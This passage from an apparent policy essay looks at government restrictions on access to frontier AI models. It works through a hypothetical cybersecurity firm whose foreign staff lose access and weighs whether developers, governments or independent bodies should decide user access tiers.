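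New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and registration begins in November 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety practices and to report an incident within 72 hours. A developer covered by Illinois law has to check that state's duties separately, because complying with California's act does not by itself ensure compliance in Illinois.

The federal government wants fewer state AI rules. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* connects the June order to a December 2025 order on overriding state AI laws, and Pillsbury describes a draft bill that would temporarily suspend some of those laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers have to comply with state laws unless Congress or a court relieves them.

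### A team in three countries

Suppose a 20-person company protects hospital networks and relies on a hosted US model to analyse malware. One afternoon, the government bars all foreign nationals from the model.

| Office | Staff | Keep access? |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 7 US citizens | Yes |
| Boston | 1 permanent resident | Unclear |
| Boston | 2 people on work visas | No |
| Toronto | 1 US citizen | Yes |
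| Toronto | 4 Canadians | No |
| Berlin | 5 Germans | No |

Blocking the two foreign offices would wrongly exclude the American in Toronto and leave both visa holders in Boston with access. The permanent resident is a harder case because ordinary US export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, but the phrase "any foreign national" could include them. The company should get the supplier's answer in writing.

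In June, all 20 would have lost access because Anthropic could not tell who was eligible. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so it can collect citizenship data, according to HSF Kramer. If the company already has a reliable list of who is eligible, the supplier can restore access for the eight US citizens sooner. The preparations below would help with restoring their access and with everyone else's work.

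| Prepare | What to include |
|---|---|
| Staff record | Each user's citizenship, permanent residence and location, with evidence; visible to very few people |
| Usage record | Individual accounts, the model version, and which projects depend on it |
| Contract with the supplier | Prompt notice, suspension of individual users instead of the whole account, export of the company's data, refunds for lost service |
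| Contracts with hospitals | A right to change models, and no promise that depends on one of them |
| Fallback | A tested substitute, with saved prompts and sample cases |

Collecting citizenship data creates legal risks, because European privacy law allows an employer to collect only what it needs and US law restricts discrimination by citizenship. The company should get legal advice before using the data for anything except controlling access to the model. A contract cannot oblige the supplier to disobey an order, and with 90 minutes' warning, a notice clause will not give the company much time to respond.

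On the day, the company should close the affected accounts and forbid anyone to use a colleague's login. It should also ask a lawyer whether eligible staff may pass the model's answers to the others, since an answer could contain controlled technology even if the model is no longer restricted. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the June order because its Canadian teams had lost access. A lawsuit may eventually help, but it is too slow for urgent work such as analysing this week's malware.

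An older model from the same supplier is the easiest substitute, because the June letter named only two models. A rival US model may become unavailable at nearly the same time, as GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release showed. An open-weight model on the company's own servers is the hardest for a supplier or government to switch off, but it will probably be months behind and the company has to secure it.

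How much to spend on a fallback depends on the chance of an interruption. The June controls lasted 18 days, including 12 weekdays. If a hypothetical company loses $5,000 each working day without the model and expects a similar interruption once every five years, its average loss is $12,000 a year. A fallback that can do 60% of the work is then worth up to $7,200 a year. For a hospital in the middle of an attack, the harm would go far beyond the financial loss.

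### Who should run the tiers

Developers, governments or independent bodies could decide which users belong in which tier. Toh and Jain's MAIAM would move this decision from developers to regulatory bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, and an international standards body would publish common criteria.

MAIAM has three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. Model weights could be open in the first tier and sometimes in the second, but not in the third. A regulator would rate a model on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of mistakes in its field, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. The highest of the four ratings decides the tier.

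This rule is cautious, but a single rating that is too high can restrict a model unnecessarily. If a model belongs in the middle tier on all four measures, and each rating has an independent 10% chance of being too high, the model has a 34% chance of being placed in the top tier. The AAV gene-therapy model might be placed there because it designs biological material, even though it does nothing autonomously and works on a harmless virus. Hospitals could then no longer download it, although NTI's framework would let them.

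| | Developers | Governments | Independent bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Know the model and see how people use it | Know about attackers, partly from secret sources | Skilled testers, but few of them |
| Accountability | Contracts and some published rules | Courts and elected bodies, if the rules are public | Depends on their charter and freedom to publish |
| Speed | Minutes to close an account | Hours for an emergency order; months or years for a rule | Usually weeks for an evaluation |
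| Likely favourites | Large customers | Political allies and domestic firms | Whoever funds them |

Toh and Jain regard developers as fast but unverified, and regulators as authoritative but slow and coarse. The US government only partly fits their description of regulators. In June, the Commerce Department stopped access to two models in an afternoon, but the government had still not published its review framework in September.

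Government control also has a political risk. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over military uses of its models when Commerce imposed the ban. There is no public evidence that the dispute caused the ban, but without published criteria the company could not easily rule it out. Representative Lori Trahan complained about how officials were choosing companies: "No law. No process. No oversight."

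A technical institute can also face such pressure. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI's previous director lost the job after four days, amid White House concerns about his ties to Anthropic. CAISI is independent only of developers, although Toh and Jain count national institutes as independent. A body that depends on developers for its income is exposed to pressure from them instead. Funding the body through a levy on all large developers, set by law and paid regardless of its decisions, would reduce both kinds of pressure.

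Dividing the work seems better than giving all of it to one organization. An independent body could publish the criteria and hear appeals, since neither task has to be done within minutes. Developers could check users against the criteria and suspend accounts, because they see misuse first. Governments could share what they know about attackers and keep the power to restrict a model in an emergency. A shared platform could check users and suspend accounts on behalf of small biological laboratories.

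The emergency power should expire unless the government renews it with written reasons. Under a 14-day limit, Commerce would have had to give written reasons on 26 June, the day it released the more powerful Mythos 5 but kept the safer Fable 5 offline.
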